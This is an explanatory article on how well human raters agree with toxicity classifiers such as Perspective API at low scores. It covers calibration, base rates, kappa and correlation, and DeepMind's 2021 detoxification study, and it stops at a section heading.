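# How well human raters agree with toxicity classifiers when toxicity scores are low

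## Toxicity scores, human ratings and what counts as the low range

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that people are more likely to find offensive. News sites use them to moderate reader comments, and researchers use them to measure how much abusive text is produced by language models, such as those behind chatbots. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered for free since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation.

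Many language models now get toxicity scores close to 0 on ordinary tests, but researchers still compare models in this range, and papers still report that new methods lower toxicity further. These reports are useful only if scores close to 0 still track what people find toxic and people agree with each other enough for a score to track their judgments, and both conditions are open to doubt.

### From votes to a score

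A classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. The main public collection comes from Civil Comments, a company that ran comment sections for news sites until 2017 and then released about 1.8 million comments for research. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that each comment usually had ten raters, while VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives a range of three to ten, with a few comments going to thousands of people.

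Raters choose one of four answers, which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". In the version of the instructions that *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) adapted for the AI company DeepMind, "Toxic" covers text that is disrespectful, unreasonable or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave, and "Not Toxic" covers neutral, civil or friendly text. Raters are told to choose the unsure answer when in doubt. They often have reason for doubt, because the instructions do not specify whether sarcasm, a neutral report of a crime, or a quotation of abuse by someone who objects to it counts as toxic.

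The question raters answer also differs from the published definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas the rating instructions require only one of the two. A cheerful obscenity between friends doesn't meet the definition, because it is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away. A rater who follows the instructions may still mark it toxic.

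Researchers then turn the votes into a score, usually the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. For a yes-or-no label, they use a cutoff of 0.5, according to Hugging Face's dataset card for *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. Borkan and colleagues count 8% of the Civil Comments texts as toxic.

Other rules for combining votes can give a different result from the same votes. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, score the answers from −2 (very toxic) through −1 (toxic) and 0 (unsure) to 1 (not toxic), and count a comment as toxic when its mean is below zero. If two of five raters answer "very toxic" and three answer "not toxic", the fraction is 0.4, so the comment is not toxic by majority. But the mean is (−4 + 3) / 5 = −0.2, so it is toxic under Goyal and colleagues' rule. The treatment of unsure votes also affects the score. Welbl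 and colleagues discard them. One of their examples, a model's continuation of a bitter remark about lenient sentences for rape, drew three votes for "not toxic", three for "not sure" and one for "very toxic". The human score is 1/4, or 0.25, without the unsure votes, and 1/7, or 0.14, with them in the denominator. Differences of this size are large at the bottom of the scale, though they hardly matter for a comment that everyone finds vile.

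The classifier is trained to match these numbers as closely as possible across the whole collection. If seven of ten raters called a comment toxic, for example, its training target can be 0.7. The score is therefore an estimate of how raters would vote. Welbl and colleagues stress that a text scored 0.7 need not be nastier than one scored 0.5, because a higher score indicates only more certainty that the text is toxic. The next section discusses whether 0.7 can literally mean a 70% chance. Welbl and colleagues add that such classifiers learn from forum and news comments, so scoring a language model's output applies them to text they weren't built for.

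### The two measures from RealToxicityPrompts

Most work on toxic language models still follows the method of Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale so that toxic sentences would be well represented. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, and about 22,000 of these prompts scored as toxic themselves. A language model then continues each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Perspective API scores every continuation.

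Two summary figures come out of this. Expected Maximum Toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Probability of Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches 0.5. (Some later papers require a score above 0.5, which makes little practical difference.)

A toy model with four prompts and five continuations each shows how the arithmetic goes. The scores are invented.

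| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest | Reaches 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.62 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.08 | no |
| C | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.55 | yes |
| D | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.15 | 0.15 | no |

Expected Maximum Toxicity is (0.62 + 0.08 + 0.55 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.35. Probability of Toxicity is 2/4 = 0.50. The average of all twenty scores, which some papers report instead, is 0.10.

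Both 2020 measures describe only a model's worst outputs, so sixteen of the twenty scores have no influence on either. Halving all sixteen leaves Expected Maximum Toxicity at 0.35 and Probability of Toxicity at 0.50. But lowering the single score of 0.62 to 0.48 cuts Probability of Toxicity in half, to 0.25, and reduces Expected Maximum Toxicity to 0.315.

Sampling more continuations per prompt makes it more likely that at least one reaches a toxicity score of 0.5. If each of 25 continuations had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 0.22. A Probability of Toxicity of 0.01 means that 1% of prompts produce at least one such continuation. If all continuations were equally likely to reach 0.5, that would correspond to roughly one continuation in 2,500. These conversions are rough because real toxic outputs cluster on certain prompts, but they suggest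 that very few texts separate two models with low results.

The results in 2020 were not low. On non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had an Expected Maximum Toxicity of 0.51 and a Probability of Toxicity of 0.48. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. The much larger GPT-3 did no better.

### Dependence on Perspective API, and its closure

That study measured toxicity with Perspective API, as have many others. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the tool. Of these, 18 critique it, and 83 test it as a classifier, often as the baseline for a new one. Another 50 use it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 to filter the training data of language models, and 61 to evaluate language models.

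Jigsaw will end this service after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still used it on models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, citing among other reasons "its established credibility in academic research".

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore an old text or score a new one on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline but does not cover text from next year's models. The usual open substitute is Detoxify, a classifier trained on the data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. Researchers can download and rerun it, but the notion of toxicity behind it is much the same as Perspective's.

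Comparisons of Perspective scores over time were unreliable even while the service ran, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version of Perspective. Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by a net 49% although the texts had not changed. A researcher who compares new scores with figures published years earlier may find a reduction of that size without having changed the model being tested. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from the published documentation, so abuse later in a long chatbot reply would not affect the score.

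### Where models score now

Developers can lower a model's toxicity by filtering its training data, removing documents that a classifier scores above some limit so that the model has less abuse to imitate. They can also steer generation, for instance by attaching a small toxicity classifier to the model's internal state and shifting that state, word by word, towards text the classifier scores as harmless. Or they can filter outputs, generating several candidates and keeping one with a low score. Chatbot makers also train the model to follow instructions and decline abusive requests. The filtering and steering methods usually rely on a toxicity classifier, and if the same classifier then grades the result, its mistakes go unnoticed. Welbl and colleagues therefore used different classifiers for filtering outputs and for grading them.

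*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts through two open models, Llama and OLMo, 100 times each. It describes the vast majority of the prompts as unlikely to draw a toxic reply from current models, although some still do. *TriEval* (2026) reports average toxicity scores of 0.050 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, 0.060 for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.085 for Mistral 7B.

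In *TriEval*, all four models refused every negative prompt, and none produced anything harmful. *TriEval* attributes the differences in their toxicity scores to style, since Mistral 7B wrote long, apologetic refusals and Claude Haiku wrote short ones. The reduction from 0.085 to 0.050 therefore reflects a shorter refusal rather than less harmful content, even though a 41% drop looks substantial.

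These are small models, and most of them date from 2023 and 2024. Comparable figures for the strongest systems are scarce, partly because developers have moved on to other tests. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) checked the technical reports for several models and found no toxicity evaluation in those for OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. However, open models are not obviously a poor guide to them. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested toxicity along with many other things, and some open models matched or beat leading proprietary ones on their overall measure of trustworthiness.

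Low scores depend on the prompts. Kini and colleagues used 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Ordinary instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) had an expected toxicity of 17.7% on Perspective's scale, or 13.5% when told to avoid toxic content. Models retrained on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning had an expected toxicity of 41.9%, and telling them to avoid toxic content lowered this only to 40.9%, even though Kini and colleagues scored just the final answers and not the reasoning. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and between 34% and 40% of the replies were toxic. Current models therefore score low on ordinary prompts, but on hostile ones only as long as their refusal training still works.

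### Two meanings of "low"

The common claim that people and classifiers disagree most at low scores has two meanings, which are easy to confuse.

The toy model's average score is 0.10. Eighteen of its twenty texts score 0.15 or less, and the other two score 0.55 and 0.62. The "low range" can refer to low-scoring texts, which here means the eighteen, or to a model with a low average score, which includes all twenty of its texts. A text is conventionally called low-scoring if the classifier scores it below 0.25, which is the lowest of the four bands that Gehman and colleagues used for sampling.

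If the claim is about low-scoring texts, it means that people find some of the eighteen toxic. These are false negatives, toxic texts that the classifier fails to flag. If they are common, the model is worse than its score suggests, and a lower score might only reflect abuse that the classifier cannot detect.

If the claim is instead about low-scoring models, it means that people find nothing wrong with the outputs that score 0.55 and 0.62. These outputs are false positives, harmless texts that the classifier flags. If they are common, the model is already less toxic than its score suggests, and further reductions in the score come from suppressing harmless text. Because both RealToxicityPrompts measures depend on the highest scores, even a few false positives can account for most of the remaining toxicity score.

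The claim about models and the claim about texts are compatible, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the most cited study, published by DeepMind in 2021, human raters and the classifier disagreed most about the rare high-scoring outputs of models that had been made less toxic, so the study supports the claim about models. The claim about texts needs evidence from people reading material that the classifier passed as harmless, which other researchers have gathered on quite different kinds of text.

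We also can't infer much about a model from a low-scoring text it wrote. GPT-2 is a toxic model by today's standards, but when *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) retested it without detoxification, 95.8% of the outputs scored below 0.5, with the majority clustered near zero. Detoxification mostly changes the remaining few per cent.

### How to measure agreement

"Disagreement" can mean that raters disagree with the classifier or with each other, and researchers use different statistics for the two cases.

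The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which two judgements match. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had three of its authors judge 100 GPT-2 outputs and reported 80% agreement with Perspective API's scores. Agreement was 88% for 100 human-written web documents. Such percentages are easy to overrate, because two judges who label at random will also agree part of the time.

Spearman correlation is the usual way to compare scores with human ratings. It measures only how closely two sets of numbers agree on the order of the same items, and it runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Suppose a classifier gives five texts scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90, and the fractions of raters who call them toxic are 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The two orders differ only by a swap of the first two texts, and the correlation is 0.9. If only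 the three lowest-scoring texts are compared, the same swap lowers the correlation to 0.5. Agreement about order is harder to achieve within a narrow band of scores, so a weak correlation there does not by itself show that the classifier performs worse.

Spearman correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low. If a classifier ranked texts exactly as the raters did but gave each one a tenth of its proper score, the correlation would still be perfect, but the classifier would miss almost all toxic texts at a threshold of 0.5.

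Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance when they sort texts into categories. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two raters each call half of 100 comments toxic, they would agree on about 50 by chance alone. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

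Krippendorff's alpha has the same end points as kappa and a similar logic, but it is based on disagreements. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the texts. It is practical for toxicity research because it works for any number of raters, can be calculated even when raters skip some texts, and can treat "very toxic" against "not toxic" as a bigger disagreement than "very toxic" against "toxic". Like kappa, it can be low when nearly all the texts are harmless, even if the raters are no less careful than usual.

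## What scores and agreement figures mean when toxic text is rare

About 8% of the Civil Comments texts are toxic. The share may be 1% or less among a current language model's replies to ordinary prompts. When toxic text is that rare, the same toxicity score or agreement figure means something different, even if the classifier and the raters work as before.

### What a score means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed share of toxic texts, so that 70% of the texts scored 0.7 are toxic. Gehman and colleagues interpret Perspective scores this way because Jigsaw calibrated them with isotonic regression. This method sorts labelled texts by the classifier's raw output and replaces each output with the share of toxic texts near it, while ensuring that a higher output never gets a lower share. Welbl and colleagues also describe the scores as calibrated probabilities.

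Hartmann and colleagues call Jigsaw's toxicity scores uncalibrated. Citing Jigsaw's documentation from 2017, they report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, which no real collection resembles. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, add that Jigsaw did not publish the full method. As they understand it, the main aim was to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff for moderators each time Jigsaw updated the model.

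These accounts are compatible. Isotonic regression on an evenly split set produces real probabilities, but only for sets in which half the texts are toxic. Elsewhere the score needs a correction for the base rate. On the evenly split set, a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, because toxic texts get that score three times as often as harmless ones. In another set, those odds have to be multiplied by the odds that a text is toxic before anyone has seen its score:

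true odds = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

Here s is the score and b is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the second factor is 1/99, so a score of 0.75 gives true odds of 3/99, which is a probability of 3/102, or about 3%. The table applies the formula to other scores. Its figures are calculations that assume the even split, not measurements.

| Score | Chance of being toxic if 50% of texts are toxic | If 10% are | If 1% are |
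|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

When 1% of texts are toxic, a text must score 0.99 to have an even chance of being toxic. A text that scores 0.5, the cutoff for Probability of Toxicity, is no more likely to be toxic than one picked at random.

### What people say about texts with a given score

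Human ratings support correcting the scores downward. Vidgen and colleagues had five trained raters label 1,000 tweets directed at candidates in the 2017 UK general election, with 50 from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective's scale. At a score of about 0.7, the probability that the majority called a tweet toxic was only about 0.2. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that toxic comments did not outnumber benign ones in any score band and were roughly as numerous only in the highest.

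Both results are close to the table's 10% column. That base rate is plausible for political talk on social media. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, estimated that 9.4% of comments on news topics on Twitter in 2022 were toxic, compared with 7.8% on Reddit and 12.9% on YouTube. But the fit is loose, because with a 10% base rate the formula predicts about 184 toxic tweets in a sample spread evenly over the scale, and none of Vidgen and colleagues' raters found more than 103.

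A badly calibrated classifier can still rank texts well. In the same sample, a randomly chosen toxic tweet had a higher Perspective score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 90% of the time. Calibration can be measured together with ranking by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not). On the tweets that Vidgen and colleagues set aside for testing, the Brier score was 0.25, the same as if every tweet had been given a score of 0.5. When they replaced the Perspective scores with probabilities estimated from the other tweets' labels, the Brier score fell to 0.06.

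Many users read a score as the share of readers who would find the text toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes a score of 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge the text toxic. In a GitHub discussion, a user quotes Jigsaw's documentation as saying that 8 out of 10 people would find a comment with that score toxic, and a reply describes Detoxify's scores as similar probabilities. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) also quotes the documentation, which describes a score as the likelihood that a reader will find the comment toxic.

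A toxicity score can represent the share of readers who object to a text or the chance that most of them do. Suppose 100 texts each score 0.1. If the score is a share of readers, one reader in ten objects to each text, and no text is toxic by majority vote. If it is the chance of a toxic majority label, most readers object to about ten of the texts. A developer who wants to reduce harm would respond differently to the two cases.

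Under either reading, we can't take a model's average score as the share of its outputs that are toxic unless the scores are calibrated for that model's output. In two of Wu and Resnick's simulations, 20% of items were positive, but adding up uncalibrated scores gave estimates of 35% and 40%. Likewise, the average scores of 0.050 to 0.085 in *TriEval* do not mean that 5% to 8.5% of the replies were toxic.

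### Why detoxification may break the correction

The base-rate formula assumes that toxic texts have the same spread of scores in the new set as in the calibration set, and that harmless texts do too. Only the proportions of the two may differ. Wu and Resnick call this assumption "stable class-conditional densities". The alternative assumption, a "stable calibration curve", is that a text with a given score is equally likely to be toxic in every set. A researcher can then apply the curve from one set to another without correcting for the base rate.

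Choosing the wrong assumption can produce large errors in the estimated share of positives. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the classifier was weak, the calibration curve was stable and the true share was 33%, but a method that assumed stable densities estimated 98%. In another, the densities were stable and the true share was 60%, but a method that assumed a stable calibration curve estimated 24%. With a strong classifier, the corresponding errors were about 3 and 7 percentage points.

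Detoxification may violate both assumptions, because a filter removes the toxic texts that a classifier detects and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, 100 of them toxic. Of the toxic texts, 80 score above 0.5 and 20 score below 0.25. Of the harmless ones, 100 score above 0.5 and 9,800 score below 0.25. A filter then removes 72 of the 80 high-scoring toxic texts and 50 of the 100 high-scoring harmless ones.

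The base rate drops from 1% to 0.28%, but the risk that a low-scoring text is toxic stays at 0.20% because the filter did not affect those texts. According to the formula, that risk should have dropped in about the same proportion as the base rate, to 0.06%. Among high-scoring texts, the toxic share falls from 44% (80 of 180) to 14% (8 of 58), so the calibration curve has changed as well. DeepMind's 2021 comparison of human and automatic ratings of detoxified models found a similar drop among high-scoring outputs.

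### Kappa falls when toxic text is rare

Rarity also affects agreement figures between raters. In a hypothetical example, two raters label 10,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic. Each rater recognises 90% of the toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

- Both flag 81 of the toxic texts (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and 1 of the harmless ones (0.01 × 0.01 × 9,900), or 82 in total.
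- Neither flags 1 of the toxic texts and 9,703 of the harmless ones, or 9,704 in total.
- They therefore agree on 9,786 texts, or 97.86%.
- Each rater flags 90 toxic and 99 harmless texts, or 1.89% of the total. By chance alone they would agree on 0.0189² + 0.9811² = 96.29%.
- Kappa is (0.9786 − 0.9629) / (1 − 0.9629), or about 0.42.

The next table repeats this calculation for other base rates, with the same two raters throughout.

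| Base rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of a rater's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 99% |
| 8% | 96.7% | 0.78 | 89% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.42 | 48% |
| 0.2% | 98.0% | 0.14 | 15% |

As toxic text becomes rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls sharply, even if the raters are just as careful. Raw agreement is the more misleading of the two. When 0.2% of texts are toxic, a classifier that never flags anything matches the true labels 99.8% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

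At a base rate of 0.2%, about 85% of each rater's flags are mistakes, so a single flag is poor evidence that a text is toxic. The fall in kappa reflects how unreliable the labels are for picking out toxic texts in that set, so it isn't merely an artefact. But it doesn't show that these raters understand toxicity less well than raters with a kappa of 0.80 on another set.

Differences in raters' standards can also lower kappa. The five raters in Vidgen and colleagues' study had a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.37. Toxic tweets were fairly rare in their sample, but the raters also applied very different standards. One flagged 12 of the 1,000 tweets, and another flagged 103. Even if the second rater had flagged all 12 of those tweets, the kappa between the two would be only 0.19. Vidgen and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to their instructions, which gave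 little more than Perspective's one-sentence definition. If researchers publish how many texts each rater flagged, readers can see whether rarity or different standards lowered the kappa.

Agreement figures also depend on which texts the raters read. Welbl and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 across all their models, but they deliberately gave the raters extra high-scoring texts. The same raters would probably have had a lower alpha on a random sample of the models' output, where toxic text is rarer.

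### Correlation shrinks within a narrow range

Researchers often report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, instead of Spearman correlation. Both tend to shrink when the scores hardly vary. Suppose each text's human rating equals its classifier score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 (ignoring the fact that ratings can't go below 0 or above 1). If the errors are unrelated to the scores, the Pearson correlation is

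r = σ / √(σ² + 0.15²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ is 0.289 and the correlation is 0.89. For scores between 0 and 0.25, it is 0.43, and for scores between 0 and 0.1 it is only 0.19. The typical error is the same in all three cases.

When toxic text is rare enough, there is no correlation to report. In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers*, Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025) had small open models write character descriptions, scene-setting passages and conversations in 29 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the texts for toxicity from 1 (extremely toxic) to 5 (harmless). Thirty volunteers, all native speakers, rated some of the same texts in five of the languages.

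GPT-4o gave a 5 to every scene-setting passage and every conversation that people also rated. Njifenjou and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for these ratings because the formula divides by the standard deviation of each set, and GPT-4o's was zero. People still largely agreed with GPT-4o, giving the passages an average of 4.80 and the conversations 4.70. For the character descriptions, GPT-4o's ratings varied slightly, and the Pearson correlation was 0.07, although the averages were 4.98 for GPT-4o and 4.83 for people. On the same descriptions, the correlation was 0.33 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance to the assigned topics.

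Njifenjou and colleagues reasonably conclude that people and GPT-4o both found the texts mostly non-toxic, but the two did not agree completely. Human ratings of the conversations averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.74, so between 14% and 22% of the ratings must have been below 5. Some must have been 3 or lower, because ratings of only 4 and 5 could not vary that much. GPT-4o rated all of these conversations as harmless. Since the set contained so little toxic text, neither the missing correlation nor the similar averages can show how well GPT-4o would recognise it.

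In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between their own judgments and Perspective scores on web documents, but only 0.65 on GPT-2's output. The gap may be partly due to a narrower range of scores on the GPT-2 text, or Perspective may be worse at scoring machine-written text. The paper doesn't report the spread of scores in the two samples, so the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

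A high correlation over the whole scale may not hold at the bottom. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify on tweets. The two could still rank texts that score below 0.25 quite differently, so this figure doesn't establish that Detoxify is a good replacement for Perspective in that range.

### Error rates and their intervals

A good classifier can therefore have a low kappa or a weak correlation among low-scoring texts, and a bad one can have 99% raw agreement. The false negative rate (the share of toxic texts the classifier misses) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts it flags) are more informative. Each is calculated from only one kind of text, so neither changes just because toxic text becomes rarer.

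Both rates do change if the texts themselves change. In the filtering example, with a cutoff of 0.5, the false negative rate rises from 20% (20 of 100 toxic texts) to 71% (20 of 28), even though the classifier is the same. So researchers have to measure these rates on the output of the model they are studying, rather than reuse rates from news comments or an earlier model. They also need to give the cutoff, because the number of texts counted as toxic depends on it. In Vidgen and colleagues' data, one candidate received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7.

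The false negative rate is harder to measure than the false positive rate because toxic texts are rare. Suppose raters read 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and find 10 toxic, of which the classifier missed 3. The false negative rate is 30%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If the classifier also flagged 10 of the 990 harmless texts, the false positive rate is 1%, with a much narrower interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

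Reading more high-scoring texts won't find the toxic texts a classifier misses, since those have low scores. Vidgen and colleagues found that raters judged nearly all low-scoring tweets non-toxic, and *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* also found the smallest errors at low scores. But even a small toxic share can matter when most texts score low. If 9,600 of 10,000 texts score below 0.25 and 0.5% of them are toxic, there are 48 toxic texts in that group. If 12% of the other 400 are toxic, there are 48 more. A classifier with a cutoff of 0.25 would then miss half of the toxic texts, even though 99.5% of the texts it passed were non-toxic.

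Raters have to read many low-scoring texts to rule out even a small toxic share. If they find nothing toxic in n randomly chosen low-scoring texts, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the toxic share is roughly 3/n. Vidgen and colleagues' sample had 250 tweets with scores below 0.25, so even if none had been toxic, the upper limit would have been about 1.2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 texts, none of them toxic.

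Average human ratings also need confidence intervals. Welbl and colleagues prompted one of their filtered models with tweets in African-American English and report an average human toxicity score of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03, based on 100 samples. The true average could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.08, and a comparison between two such models would be even less certain.

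## DeepMind's 2021 comparison of human and automatic ratings of detoxified models

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reduced a language model's toxicity scores to nearly zero and then had people rate its outputs. The raters agreed with the classifier that the detoxified versions were less toxic overall, but disagreed with it about the few outputs that still scored high.

### Three ways to lower the score

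The model had 1.4 billion parameters and no chatbot training, so it could only continue text. It was trained on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents that had already been filtered with a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms. As a result, only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, compared with 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training data.

Welbl and colleagues tried three interventions, alone and in combination.

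Welbl and colleagues trained new versions of the model on the C4 documents with Perspective scores of at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cutoffs kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection. The strictest filter therefore removed 78% of the documents, although fewer than 1% were likely to be toxic according to Perspective's scores. For moderating comments, Welbl and colleagues describe cutoffs of 0.7 to 0.9 as advisable.

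With the output filter, the model generates up to four continuations of a prompt, and a second classifier scores them. Welbl and colleagues trained this classifier on Civil Comments, starting from BERT, a language model often used for classifying text. The filter returns the first continuation that scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none does.

DeepMind steered the model with an existing method, Plug and Play Language Models, which shifts the model's internal state as it generates text. A penalty limits how far its predictions move from the original ones.

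The table gives the Probability of Toxicity for each version.

| Version | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
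| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The output filter was the most effective single method. Adding steering to the two filters slightly reduced Expected Maximum Toxicity, from 0.28 to 0.25 on toxic prompts and from 0.20 to 0.18 on non-toxic ones, but didn't lower Probability of Toxicity any further on either.

The best earlier result was for GPT-2 with steering, for which Gehman and colleagues had reported 0.49 on toxic prompts and 0.17 on non-toxic ones. Welbl and colleagues describe their reductions from these figures as sixfold and 17-fold. The 17-fold figure is imprecise because their result on non-toxic prompts is rounded to 0.01. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which would make the reduction anywhere from 34-fold to 11-fold.

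Part of the remaining toxicity score came from the test's format. The usual procedure cuts each continuation off after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word. A longer word cut off after "ass" can trigger a classifier. Welbl and colleagues retested the same models with up to 100 tokens and without unfinished sentences. On non-toxic prompts, Probability of Toxicity fell from 0.44 to 0.37 for the standard model, and from 0.17 to 0.04, or by about three quarters, for the model with the training filter at 0.05. Longer texts differ in other ways too, so cut-off words may not explain the whole drop.

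### How people rated the outputs

For each version, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens, three quarters of them from non-toxic prompts. A random sample would have contained almost no high-scoring text, so they drew 105 texts (35%) scoring below 0.25, 105 (35%) from 0.25 to 0.5, 45 (15%) from 0.5 to 0.75, and 45 (15%) from 0.75 upwards. They sorted texts into these bands by the score of the prompt and continuation together, so a toxic prompt could put a harmless continuation in a high band.

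The raters were contractors on Google's internal labelling platform with about an hour of training. At least three of the 49 raters read each text. They saw the prompt but rated only what the continuation added to it. One example in their instructions is "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses." The continuation "in nice houses", though harmless alone, counts as toxic because it completes a toxic statement. If the sentence ends with "in squalor" instead, the continuation is not toxic. Perspective cannot make this distinction when it scores a continuation alone. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Perspective for treating toxicity as identifiable in an isolated text.

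Welbl and colleagues averaged the human ratings for each version, weighting the texts to undo the oversampling of high scores. If, for example, 98% of a model's outputs score below 0.25 and 0.2% score 0.75 or more, each of the 105 low-scoring texts in the sample counts for about 0.9% of the average (0.98/105), and each of the 45 high-scoring texts for about 0.004% (0.002/45). One low-scoring text that everybody calls toxic then raises the average as much as 210 high-scoring texts that everybody calls toxic.

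Agreement among the human raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.48 across all versions. Welbl and colleagues call this fair and similar to the agreement in earlier studies. Detoxification therefore didn't make the raters disagree noticeably more, at least on samples with this mix of scores.

The raters chose "not sure" in only about 1% of cases, even though the instructions told them to do so when in doubt. Their doubts mostly show up as split votes instead. One continuation reports that people could hear a man being struck and killed by a motorbike from more than 1.5 km away. Three raters called it non-toxic, two toxic, and two were unsure. Besides news of this kind, sarcasm and quoted abuse, Welbl and colleagues list several types of text that the instructions left open:

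- discriminatory political opinions
- rudeness towards hateful groups, such as Nazis
- slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, when the author's identity is unknown
- sexual content, from flirtation to articles on sexual health
- text that is only partly comprehensible
- text whose meaning depends on missing context.

Better instructions would probably settle some of these cases. Reclaimed slurs are harder, because a language model has no identity that could make their use acceptable. For that reason, Welbl and colleagues considered such words unsafe in a model's output, but they did not say so in their instructions to raters.

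More than six in ten raters said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. To reduce the strain, Welbl and colleagues limited texts with toxicity scores above 0.5 to at most 30% of the total, so they could learn less about high-scoring outputs.

### Agreement on averages, disagreement on high scores

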